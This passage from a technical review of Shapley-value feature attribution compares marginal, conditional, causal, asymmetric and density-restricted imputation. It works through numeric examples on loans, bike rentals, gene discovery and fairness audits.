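For the input x1 = −2, x2 = 0, all three return 0, which is 0.40 below the average output. The marginal scores below use Rozenfeld's formulas for the first two.

| Model | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
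|---|---|---|
| Formula x1·x2 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Tree that splits first on x2 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Tree that uses only x1 | −0.40 | 0 |

The score of x2 is positive, negative or zero depending on the model, although the models give the same output for every possible input. This effect can also grow without limit. For example, the formula would give x2 a score of +2.30 at x1 = −10, even though the output is still 0.

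Rozenfeld also looked at about 680,000 French motor insurance policies. French insurers give each driver a bonus-malus score, which starts at 100 and falls with years of safe driving, so few very young drivers have a score near 50. Rozenfeld trained a model to predict the frequency of claims and computed marginal Shapley values for 3,150 policies in two ways, first with background data from drivers of all ages and then with background data from drivers of the same age. The second method gives no Shapley value for age itself. Changing the background considerably changed the Shapley values of the bonus-malus feature, which depends strongly on age, but barely changed those of the other features. Since the true contributions are unknown, this doesn't establish which values are better.

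### A feature that matters can score zero

Marginal imputation guarantees that an unused feature gets a score of zero, but in practice people often want to infer from a low score that a feature is unimportant. They commonly average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard or neglect the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent scientific papers that interpret such averages, including one by Bernard and colleagues that picked the top 20 of 48 variables in a model of physiological age.

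Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can affect a model's output and still have a SHAP value of zero at every data point. They construct a model with two features whose data all lie on a ring. The output changes with both features around the ring. But marginal imputation also evaluates the model off the ring, where no real input lies, and those outputs cancel the first feature's effect on the ring, which makes its SHAP value zero.

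We can check this by hand with the model f = x1(1 − 4·x2²) and a ring of four equally frequent data points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table gives the model's output for every combination of these x1 and x2 values, with the four data points marked.

| | x1 = −1 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | 3 | 0 (data) | −3 |
| x2 = 0 | −1 (data) | 0 | 1 (data) |
| x2 = −1 | 3 | 0 (data) | −3 |

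The output equals x1 at all four data points. Each feature is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. For the input (1, 0), where the output is 1, marginal imputation therefore gives the following.

- v(no features) = 0, the average over the data.
- v({1}) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1.
- v({2}) = ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = 0.
- v(both) = 1.

At (1, 0), x1 lowers v by 1 if it joins first and raises it by 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0 and x2 gets the full score of 1. But x2 is also 0 at (−1, 0), where the output is −1, so x2 can't explain why the output is 1 at (1, 0). x1 also scores 0 at the other three points, so its average over the data is 0. Conditional imputation instead gives x1 the full score at (1, 0), because x1 = 1 only occurs with x2 = 0.

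The failure occurs because positive and negative changes cancel, so measures that square the changes don't have this problem. If we replace x1 at each data point with a random draw from its marginal distribution, the average squared change in the output is 3. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that a measure of this kind is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature.

### What shuffling the columns can and can't fix

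Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a condition under which a SHAP value of zero does mean that a feature is irrelevant. They define the extended support as every combination of values that the features can take separately, which in the four-point example is all nine cells of the table. They prove that feature i has no effect on f anywhere in the extended support if and only if its SHAP value is zero everywhere there. In the example, x1 has a SHAP value of −2 at (1, 1), which shows that the model uses it.

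With two features, the proof takes a few lines. If the score of x1 is zero at (x1, x2), the Shapley formula gives

f(x1, x2) + v({1}) = v({2}) + v(no features),

where v({1}) depends only on x1 and v({2}) only on x2. Suppose this holds for every combination, and average both sides over the marginal distribution of x2. The first term on the left becomes v({1}), so the left side is 2·v({1}), and the right side is a constant. Therefore v({1}) is the same for every x1. Putting that back into the equation leaves f equal to something that depends only on x2. The averaging step requires the equation to hold for every x2, including in combinations that never occur, which is why zeros on the data alone are not enough. The general proof needs more algebra but has the same structure.

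The practical remedy is to shuffle each column of the dataset independently before computing SHAP values, which produces a sample from the extended support in which the features are independent. The analyst then runs KernelSHAP with the shuffled rows as both the inputs to explain and the background data, and averages the absolute scores. This takes a few extra lines of code and no change to the SHAP software. In the four-point example, the average absolute score of x1 rises from 0 to about 0.5.

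In practice, scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for small scores. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the average absolute score of feature i is at most ε, then some function that ignores feature i approximates f with a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features. They prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. This bound holds even if KernelSHAP estimates the true Shapley values badly.

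The bound is loose when there are many features. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.0025 with ten features, or below 0.000025 with a hundred.

The bound also averages the error over shuffled rows, and real inputs may be a tiny share of those rows. For example, if ten yes-or-no features are always equal and each is 1 half the time, only 2 of the 1,024 possible combinations occur in real inputs. An approximation could be completely wrong on both and still have a mean squared error of only 0.002 over the shuffled rows.

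The remedy can also keep redundant features. When two features are always equal and f = x1·x2, we could drop either one without changing any real prediction. Both have non-zero scores on the shuffled data, because each affects the output at inputs that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the remedy to people who already use SHAP to discard features. They don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this, and say that better methods exist.

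Shuffling also doesn't correct the explanation of an individual prediction. At (1, 0) in the four-point example, x1 still scores zero and x2 gets all the credit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that other researchers have made an unfair model look fair by exploiting SHAP's dependence on off-distribution inputs.

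## Does conditional imputation describe the model or the data?

Under conditional imputation, a model's behaviour on combinations of feature values that never occur can't affect the scores. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) give the statistical argument for conditional imputation in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) add experiments in which marginal imputation goes wrong, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*.

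### The best guess from partial information

Aas and colleagues treat v(S) as a guess at the model's output from only the values of the features in S. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average output conditional on those values.

Suppose we know only that an applicant to Ana's lender has a high salary. Of the high earners, 80% score 100 and 20% score 50, so conditional imputation gives an expected score of 90. Marginal imputation gives 75. As a guess of the applicant's score, 90 has a mean squared error of 0.8 × 10² + 0.2 × 40² = 400, the lowest possible for any single guess, while 75 has an error of 25² = 625.

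On this reading, a conditional score measures how much learning a feature's value changes our best guess of the output, averaged over the orders in which we could learn the features. Two models that agree on every real input must get the same scores, as the four models in the previous section did. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage because they see no reason for an explanation to depend on which of these models training happened to produce. Someone who wants to know which of them is running will see it as a drawback.

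### Explaining an outlier

Frye and colleagues tested both rules on synthetic data with 20 features. In 99% of the 10,000 points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, classified every point correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores.

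Under marginal imputation, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional imputation had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

A smaller example shows the cause. A model takes four binary features. The normal inputs, 0000 and 1111, are equally common. All other inputs are outliers, which are so rare that they barely affect the averages. The model outputs 1 for outliers and 0 for normal inputs, and we want to explain its output for 1000.

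| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only x1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One or more of the others, but not x1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1 and at least one other | 1 | 1 |

Half the normal inputs have x2 = 0, so that value is not suspicious. But marginal imputation takes the other three values from 1111 half the time. This produces 1011, which the model correctly classifies as an outlier, so x2 gets credit for an anomaly that the imputation created. The marginal scores are 0.5 for x1 and 0.17 for each of the others, while the conditional scores are 0.75 for x1 and 0.08 for each of the others. Marginal imputation still ranks x1 first here, but by a smaller margin, so noise could more easily change the ranking.

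Frye and colleagues judged the explanations against the process that generated the data, not the forest's internal rules. That standard is reasonable for a detector that makes no mistakes but would be poor for one that does. They also knew the exact conditional distribution, which an analyst with real data has to estimate.

### When the model is accurate

The argument for conditional imputation also shows how closely its scores follow the data. Suppose a classifier's output is the true probability of a label y given all the features. Averaging over the withheld features then gives the true probability given the known ones:

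v(S) = E[p(y | X) | X_S = x_S] = p(y | x_S).

The formula no longer includes the model, so every perfectly accurate classifier gets the same scores. These scores measure how well each feature predicts the label.

Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no features, such as whether someone had taken ecstasy, to predict whether that person had ever taken LSD. With so few possible answers, they could compute conditional averages directly from people whose known answers matched. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and used their accuracy as the value function. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest, averaged over the dataset. TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode, which is meant to approximate conditional imputation, roughly followed the marginal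 scores.

This is good evidence that conditional scores measure predictive information. It is also a reason not to read them as describing one particular forest, because an analyst could have got nearly the same scores from a thousand other forests without running the original forest on any subset.

The same experiments suggest that marginal scores divide up a model's accuracy poorly. Frye and colleagues trained a network to classify abalone as young or old from physical measurements, mostly closely correlated lengths and weights. Marginal imputation gave one feature a large negative share of the accuracy, as if the network would do better without it, whereas the conditional shares were positive.

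### Searching for genes

Sometimes the analyst wants to understand the data rather than the model. Chen and colleagues, whose loan experiment favoured marginal imputation, also ran an experiment on biological discovery that favoured conditional imputation. They used the activity levels of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated each patient's response to a drug. The response was the sum of the activity levels of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise, so they knew which genes affected it.

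Chen and colleagues fitted a Lasso, a linear model whose training penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. When several genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. The researchers ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value, once using conditional imputation and once using marginal. Down to any position in the ranking, the conditional list contained more of the 40 true genes than the marginal list, and both did better than a random order.

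We can see why from the model f = x1, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose x2 is the gene that affects the response, but the Lasso kept x1. The mean absolute marginal scores are 0.80 for x1 and 0 for x2, so a biologist testing genes in order of score would never test x2. The mean absolute conditional scores are 0.50 and 0.36, which keep x2 near the top of the list. If x1 is the true gene, the biologist would run one unnecessary test on x2.

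Conditional imputation helps here by crediting genes that the Lasso doesn't use, but a different model can achieve much the same. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, whose penalty spreads the coefficients over correlated genes, and explained it with marginal imputation. This combination recovered the true genes about as well as the Lasso with conditional imputation. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. Although conditional Shapley values measure the right thing for discovery, these results make them hard to recommend for a linear model.

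### False credit or evidence of a proxy?

Suppose a lender's formula deducts 10 points if the applicant is a woman. After complaints, the lender removes sex from the formula but now deducts 10 points from anyone with the title "Ms". If all the women use that title and none of the men do, every applicant gets the same score as before.

If half the applicants are women, marginal imputation gives a woman's sex a score of −5 under the old formula and 0 under the new one. Conditional imputation gives her sex and her title −2.5 each under both formulas.

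Frye and colleagues show that this substitution is possible for any model whenever the other features determine the sensitive one. In a similar case, they trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when they switched only the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its average marginal score for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional scores.

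The experiment shows that a developer can remove a marginal score while barely changing a model's decisions, but not that the second network infers people's sex from other entries. If the first network had relied on sex only a little, removing that reliance would also have left most predictions unchanged.

Defenders of marginal imputation agree with Frye and colleagues about the model's outputs but disagree about what a score is for. A defender would say that the score of −2.5 under the new formula wrongly credits the sex field, because editing that field does not change the model's output. Frye and colleagues would say that a score of zero hides a bias the model still has.

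But a non-zero conditional score is weak evidence that a model uses a proxy. Consider a third formula that depends only on income. Its average output is 60 for women and 80 for men, and so 70 overall. If we learn that an applicant is a woman before we know her income, the expected output falls by 10. If we already know her income, learning her sex changes nothing. The conditional score of her sex is the average of these two changes, −5. We cannot tell from this score whether a lender uses income to estimate repayment or uses a title to identify women. Deciding whether income is an acceptable reason requires an argument about lending, which no imputation rule can provide.

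Comparing the group averages of 60 and 80 is an easier way to find the gap. Chen and colleagues suggest conditional scores for detecting this kind of bias, but they acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can also identify stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) classify fairness criteria by the kind of irrelevance they require, which helps to separate the two readings. Demographic parity requires the outputs to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. The income formula fails this criterion, and conditional scores are relevant to it. Individual fairness, as they formalise it, requires the output to stay the same when only the attribute changes. The income formula and the formula that penalises "Ms" both pass this criterion, and marginal scores are relevant to it. An auditor who reports a score for sex without naming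 the criterion could defend calling the "Ms" formula either fair or unfair.

### Estimating the conditional values

Aas and colleagues developed the first three of the following methods for estimating v(S), and the shapr package includes them. Frye and colleagues developed versions of the last two.

- **Gaussian.** Treat the features as jointly normal, estimate their means and covariances, and draw the withheld values from the resulting conditional distribution. Draws are necessary because the spread matters when the model isn't linear. For f = x1² with r = 0.9 and x2 = 2, x1 has a conditional mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19, so v is 1.8² + 0.19 = 3.43.
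- **Copula.** Convert each feature to a normal scale using its ranks, apply the Gaussian method, and convert the draws back. This copes with skewed features but still assumes that they depend on one another as normal variables do.
- **Empirical.** Average the model's output over training rows, giving more weight to rows whose known features are close to the input's. A row at distance D gets weight exp(−D²/2σ²). With σ = 0.1, the weight is 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.01 at a distance of 0.3. A very large σ weights all rows equally, which is marginal imputation.
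- **Generative.** Train a neural network to produce plausible withheld values from any set of known ones. It needs training only once per dataset and can then serve many models.
- **Regression.** Train a second model to predict f(x) from the known features. If it is flexible enough and minimises squared error, it approaches v(S), but it needs retraining for every new f.

The Gaussian and copula methods can fail badly when their assumption is wrong. In the earlier example where x2 is always the square of x1, both methods estimate zero correlation, so for f = x2 at (2, 4) they give scores of 0 and 3 instead of 1.5 each. The empirical method makes no such assumption, but close neighbours become scarce as the number of known features grows. Aas and colleagues found that it worked well when only a few features were known, so they also tried using it for up to three known features and the Gaussian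 or copula method for more.

The tests used simulated data, for which the true conditional Shapley values could be calculated. In one experiment, a linear model had three jointly normal features with equal correlations. Each method learned from 2,000 training rows, and the errors were averages over 1,000 predictions. The original KernelSHAP did well with independent features, but every other method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally the best, but it assumes normal features, so this was its most favourable case. The experiment takes the conditional values as the truth, so it compares ways of estimating them and doesn't test whether they are the right values to estimate.

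Frye and colleagues compared the generative and regression methods by how well each predicted a model's output from part of the input. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Data | Marginal | Generative | Regression | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
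| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

Even the exact conditional average has an error, because knowing only some of the features doesn't fully determine the output. Subtracting this unavoidable error from an estimate's mean squared error leaves the mean squared difference between the estimate and the true v(S). For the drug data, the typical difference is about 0.02 for regression, 0.10 for the generative method and 0.14 for marginal imputation, on outputs that run from 0 to 1. Regression also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative method.

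In the earlier example of f = x1 at (1, 1), if the analyst estimates the correlation as 0.8 instead of 0.9, the scores change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.6 and 0.4. They still add up to 1, because v is usually accurate when we know all the features or none, and errors in between only move credit from one feature to another. Checking the total therefore can't reveal a bad estimate.

### Confidence intervals

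Most users want to know which features matter across a whole dataset, but until recently such summaries had no reliable margin of error. Gnasso provides confidence intervals for a conditional summary. The summary's value function is the negative mean squared error of v(S) as a prediction of the output, so a feature's importance is the average amount by which knowing it reduces that error.

We can check one of the simulations by hand. The model is f = 2·x1 + x3, the unused feature x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1, and all features have variance 1. Knowing x1 reduces the error by 4. Knowing x2 reduces it by 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 if we don't know x1, and by 0 if we do. The importance of x2 is the average of 2.56 and 0, which is 1.28, and x1 gets the remaining 2.72. The marginal version gives x2 an importance of 0 and x1 an importance of 4.

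With 500 rows of data, the conditional method classified x2 as important in all 60 simulated datasets. The marginal method did so in 5% of them, the rate expected by chance. This result is hard to reconcile with Gnasso's claim that the conditional summary is a valid statement of "model-internal feature use". The summary is a valid statement about which features carry information about the output.

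To estimate the summary, Gnasso needs the squared difference between the output and v(S). Squaring the difference from a noisy estimate of v(S) would add the variance of the noise to the result, so Gnasso makes two independent estimates and multiplies their differences from the output, which lets the noise average out. With independent features, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of the simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, this coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and more data didn't help. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when the copula had the wrong form. The intervals are least reliable for strongly correlated features, where the choice between marginal and conditional imputation matters most. For these features, Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for the whole correlated group or using a bootstrap to estimate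 the margin of error.

In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared marginal scores, the averages people usually report. The usual theory fails for the absolute value because it has a corner at zero, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample size grows.

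They use marginal imputation to explain the true average outcome for each combination of features, and they fit a model only to estimate that average. Their intervals therefore describe the data, even though defenders of marginal imputation want to describe the model. Marginal imputation is faithful to a given model only if that model is the function we put into the formula.

Strong correlation can also violate the assumptions made by Whitehouse and colleagues. They assume that the mixed rows created by marginal imputation could all occur in the data, and that none is too much rarer in the data than among the mixed rows. They call the second condition mild, but for two jointly normal features it holds only if the correlation is between -0.5 and 0.5.

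### When a score is zero

Positive and negative changes can cancel in conditional scores, as they can in marginal ones. For f = x1 with r = 0.9, the conditional score of x1 is x1 − 0.45·x2. At the input (0.45, 1), that score is zero and x2 gets the whole output of 0.45, although the model uses only x1.

Raskutti and colleagues ask what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, and whether a score of zero establishes that it is. A Shapley value of zero generally doesn't, because the feature may still contribute to many subsets. Some other measures do better (see the table).

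| Measure | Is it always zero for an unused feature? | What does a zero establish? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value, one prediction | Yes | Nothing on its own |
| Conditional Shapley value, one prediction | No | Nothing on its own |
| Gnasso's conditional summary | No | On real inputs, the other features determine the output |
| Rise in the lowest achievable error without the feature | No | Models of the chosen type can do equally well without it |

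The third row follows from the definition. Squared errors can't cancel, and learning one more feature never makes the best guess worse. A zero therefore means the feature never changes the guess, even when we already know all the others. The last row is about predicting the real outcome, so a feature that one model ignores may still help another.

If every mixed row can occur, as Whitehouse and colleagues assume, the real data cover the whole extended support, and the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues applies to the mean absolute marginal score. A true average of zero then does mean that the feature is irrelevant to the function being explained.

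A non-zero Shapley value doesn't show that a feature is needed, either. Raskutti and colleagues simulated chains in which one feature influences a second, which influences a third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance among the features by Shapley values, gave the first two high importance because they help predict the outcome whenever the third is withheld. A variant, MinShap, replaces the average over subsets with the smallest amount that the feature adds to any subset, and it correctly gave the first two no importance. But it failed when features mattered only in combination. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and each is 1 half the time, neither feature helps on its own. The smallest contribution of each is therefore zero, and MinShap discards both, although together they determine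 the output.

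## Can causal knowledge or restricted sampling resolve the dispute?

Marginal and conditional imputation both ignore which features cause which. Some researchers add this information, either to the value function or to the orders in which features join the coalition. Others keep marginal imputation but discard its off-distribution inputs or give them less weight. Each proposal fixes a particular failure but needs information that the model can't supply, such as a causal graph or an estimate of how common each input is.

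### Setting a feature in the world

The causal argument for marginal imputation was about typing values into a program, where changing one entry leaves the others alone. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the same reasoning to the world, where changing one thing can change others. Their value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

and they compute it from a causal graph of the features. If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter also makes the imputed temperatures colder.

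In a simplified version of their bicycle rental example, a model predicts the day's rentals as 100 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. It ignores the season, which is also in the data. Winter and summer each last half the year, with average temperatures of 5 and 25 degrees, so the average prediction is 1,500. On a winter day at 13 degrees, the model predicts 1,300.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
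|---|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| v(season) | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| v(temperature) | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| v(both) | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Score of season | 0 | −500 | −500 |
| Score of temperature | −200 | +300 | +300 |

The marginal scores describe the program, which uses only the temperature. The conditional scores describe how learning each value changes our best guess of the prediction. The causal scores describe how each value affects the prediction, including through other features. Winter lowers the prediction by making days colder, and the temperature raises it because 13 degrees is warm for winter.

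The conditional and causal scores agree here because learning that it is winter and making it winter have the same effect on the expected temperature. They would differ if the feature were ice-cream sales instead of season, with sales low on the colder half of days and high on the warmer half, and the same average temperatures as before. On a 13-degree day with low sales, conditional imputation would still give sales a score of −500, but the causal score would be 0 because reducing sales doesn't lower the temperature.

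Heskes and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional values are both special cases of causal values. The causal values equal the marginal values if features are correlated only because of common causes outside the data, and they equal the conditional values if the features all influence one another. This turns part of the dispute into a factual question about the features, but only for people who want to explain effects in the world. Someone checking what the program does would still want season to get a value of zero.

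We can also split causal values into direct and indirect effects. When we add a feature, its direct effect is the change in the average output from entering its value while keeping the distribution of the withheld features fixed. Its indirect effect is the further change when that distribution changes as a result. The season's −500 is entirely indirect. If the model also subtracted 200 rentals in winter, season would have a direct effect of −100 too, because the average output already includes half of that deduction. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

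Heskes and colleagues tried this on a model trained on real rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both at about 13 degrees, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. With marginal values, both predictions were attributed mostly to temperature, and the explanations were nearly the same. With causal values, the predictions were attributed to both season and temperature, and the explanations differed because 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanations more natural and cite psychological research on how people explain events, but they didn't test the explanations on users.

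The main practical difficulty is choosing the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues give four causal structures for two features that all produce the same joint distribution, so an analyst can't tell from the dataset alone which is right. An analyst who drew the ice-cream arrow backwards would give sales an attribution of −500 instead of 0. The method doesn't require a complete graph. Jullum and colleagues' software lets the analyst put groups of features in causal order and state whether the features within each group share an unrecorded cause. The analyst must still estimate conditional distributions, with all the difficulties of conditional imputation.

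Causal values don't avoid off-distribution inputs either. To find v(temperature) for a day at 30 degrees, we set the temperature to 30 and draw the season independently, because temperature doesn't cause the season. Half the rows therefore describe winter days at 30 degrees.

### Changing the order instead

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps conditional imputation but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. On the winter day, season must be added before temperature, so season gets −1,000 and temperature gets +800. Season's score includes the full effect of the cold weather it brings, while temperature's score includes only the effect of the day being warmer or colder than normal for the season.

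This gives up Shapley's symmetry property but keeps the other three, so two features that add the same amount to every subset can get different scores. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage when one feature determines another, because the analyst may want to credit only the cause.

They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and considered only orderings that add age, sex, native country and race before all other features. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, worth roughly 3% of the accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and in the usual average over all orderings those features are often added first and receive the credit.

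The order can also be reversed to test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two colleges. The first admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because men and women tended to apply to different departments. The second college's rates were similar to the first's, but unrecorded referrals also favoured men. When department was placed before gender, the asymmetric Shapley value of gender was zero for a model of the first college and non-zero for a model of the second. The ordinary Shapley value of gender is generally non-zero in both cases.

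The result depends on the analyst deciding beforehand that the choice of department is a legitimate influence. For the lender in the previous section whose formula depends only on income, a woman's sex gets an attribution of −10 if an auditor adds it before income and 0 if the auditor adds it after. An auditor who puts income first has already accepted income as a fair reason.

Asymmetric values also depend heavily on whether the causal arrows are real. Heskes and colleagues show this with the model from the end of the previous section, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features, x1 and x2, is 1. At (0, 0) the output is 0.5 below average, and marginal, conditional and causal imputation all give each feature −0.25. If the analyst adds an arrow from x1 to x2 even though x1 has no effect on x2, the asymmetric scores become 0 and −0.5, while the causal scores don't change.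 Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal information would cancel the method's benefits, and advise users to have an expert verify that information first.

### Does conditional imputation invent causes?

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, uses these asymmetric scores to argue against conditional imputation. For two features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of the asymmetric values for the graph in which x1 causes x2 and the graph in which x2 causes x1. On the winter day, the scores for season and temperature are (−1,000, +800) if season causes temperature and (0, −200) if temperature causes season. Their average, (−500, +300), matches the conditional column. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional imputation treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and that marginal imputation is preferable.

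The arithmetic is right, but it follows directly from the definition of the Shapley value, which averages over both orders. Calling each order a causal graph is an interpretation. Aas and colleagues would describe the orders as sequences in which someone could learn the values, and we can learn about a cause from its effect without assuming the effect caused it. Rozenfeld's objection therefore succeeds against reading conditional scores as causal effects, but not against using them to measure information.

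Rozenfeld accepts that marginal imputation works poorly when data are sparse or the model extrapolates badly, but regards these as practical problems that analysts can often reduce. This is too optimistic when a combination of feature values is impossible, because no additional data can show what the model should return for it.

### Giving credit to arrows

Another drawback of asymmetric values is that a cause never gets credit for what it adds when its effect is already known, because the cause must always join first. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring the graph's arrows instead of its features.

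If feature x1 causes feature x2 and the model takes both as inputs, there are three arrows: x1 → x2, x1 → output and x2 → output. Activating an arrow sends the feature's actual value along that arrow only, so x2 can respond to the actual x1 while the model still gets a random x1. The arrow x1 → x2 must be activated before x2 → output, but x1 → output can be activated at any point. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

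On the winter day this gives the same result as asymmetric values, −1,000 and +800, because the model doesn't use season directly. The methods differ when the model combines the two features, as in the example with independent yes-or-no features. There the arrow x1 → x2 has no effect, and whichever of the other two arrows comes last gets the whole −0.5. Of the three permitted orders, x2 → output comes last in two and x1 → output comes last in one, so x2 gets −0.33 and x1 gets −0.17. A meaningless arrow therefore distorts these scores less than it distorts the asymmetric ones (−0.5 and 0), but the two features still don't get equal scores.

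Sun and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with four features and a known graph. The average error was 6.8 for their method, 19.8 for marginal values, 31.0 for conditional values, 58.8 for causal values and 78.9 for asymmetric values. But they had to construct the correct answers themselves, by splitting each feature that had several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, computing asymmetric causal values for the copies, and adding them up. Scoring copies with one arrow each is nearly the same as scoring arrows, so the benchmark builds in the principle that the experiment was supposed to test. The low error shows that the method computes what it is meant to compute, but not that people should prefer its scores, and the result depends on the graph being correct.

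Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions from any of these methods are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state those assumptions.

### Discarding unrealistic inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to keep the causal reading of marginal imputation without its unrealistic inputs. They choose a region Z of realistic inputs and define

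v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z].

If we treat the features as separate entries in a program, we can compute this by creating the same mixed rows as in marginal imputation, discarding those outside Z, and averaging the model's output over the rest. Z can contain every input whose probability density is above a cut-off, or it can be the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. The analyst can also define Z by training a classifier to recognise realistic inputs.

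The scores depend on the cut-off. At Ana's lender, 40% of applicants have both a high salary and low debts, 40% have neither, and 10% have each of the two mixed combinations. If Z includes every combination with a share above 5%, nothing is discarded and Ana gets the marginal scores, 27 for salary and 17 for debts. If the cut-off is 20%, only applicants with both or neither remain, and their average output is 60. Knowing either of Ana's features then leaves only applicants with both, who score 100, so she gets 20 for each feature.

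With the restriction, a feature the model doesn't use is no longer guaranteed to get zero. If the lender's model awarded 100 points for a high salary and ignored debts, Ana's debts would get 0 with the lower cut-off but 25 with the higher one.

In exchange, the model's behaviour outside Z can't affect the scores. Taufiq and colleagues tested this with f = x1 and an unused feature x2 whose correlation with x1 was 0.85. They then added 5·x2 to the output, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. The table gives the share of 500 predictions for which each method scored x2 above x1.

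| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, without the restriction | 0% | Over 50% |
| Interventional, restricted to Z | 4% | About 10% |

For the original model, conditional imputation made this error in more than 30% of cases. If Z had been exact, the alteration would not have changed the restricted scores, so the rise from 4% to 10% probably comes from estimation error.

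A further test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The researchers built a classifier that used only race on realistic inputs and only two irrelevant columns, both correlated with race, on all others. Marginal and conditional imputation both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. The restricted method ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. But the experiment used the same region Z to build the deceptive model and to explain it. An auditor wouldn't know where a dishonest developer had drawn the boundary, and could include some of the altered region.

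### Weighting inputs by their density

Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, don't use a sharp boundary. Their joint-baseline value function multiplies the model's output by the probability density p of the input:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) · p(x_S, b_rest).

It uses the same mixed inputs as baseline imputation, but inputs that almost never occur contribute almost nothing. A second version averages over random baselines, as marginal imputation does.

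Yeh and colleagues also argue that conditional imputation is less robust than it seems. Suppose one of an input's values occurs in only one case in a million. When that value is known, conditional imputation averages over those rare cases alone, so a developer could change the score a lot by altering the model only on those cases, with hardly any effect on its overall behaviour. Multiplying by the density or restricting Z to inputs above a density cut-off prevents this.

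The drawback is that the scores explain f·p instead of f. If the baseline is an applicant with neither advantage, Ana's four values are 20 × 0.4 = 8 for no features, 50 × 0.1 = 5 for salary, 30 × 0.1 = 3 for debts, and 100 × 0.4 = 40 for both. Her scores are 17 and 15, which add up to 32, although her prediction is 80 points above the baseline's. The method satisfies efficiency for f·p but not for the model's output. With continuous features, recording salaries in dollars instead of thousands of dollars divides the density, and therefore every score, by 1,000.

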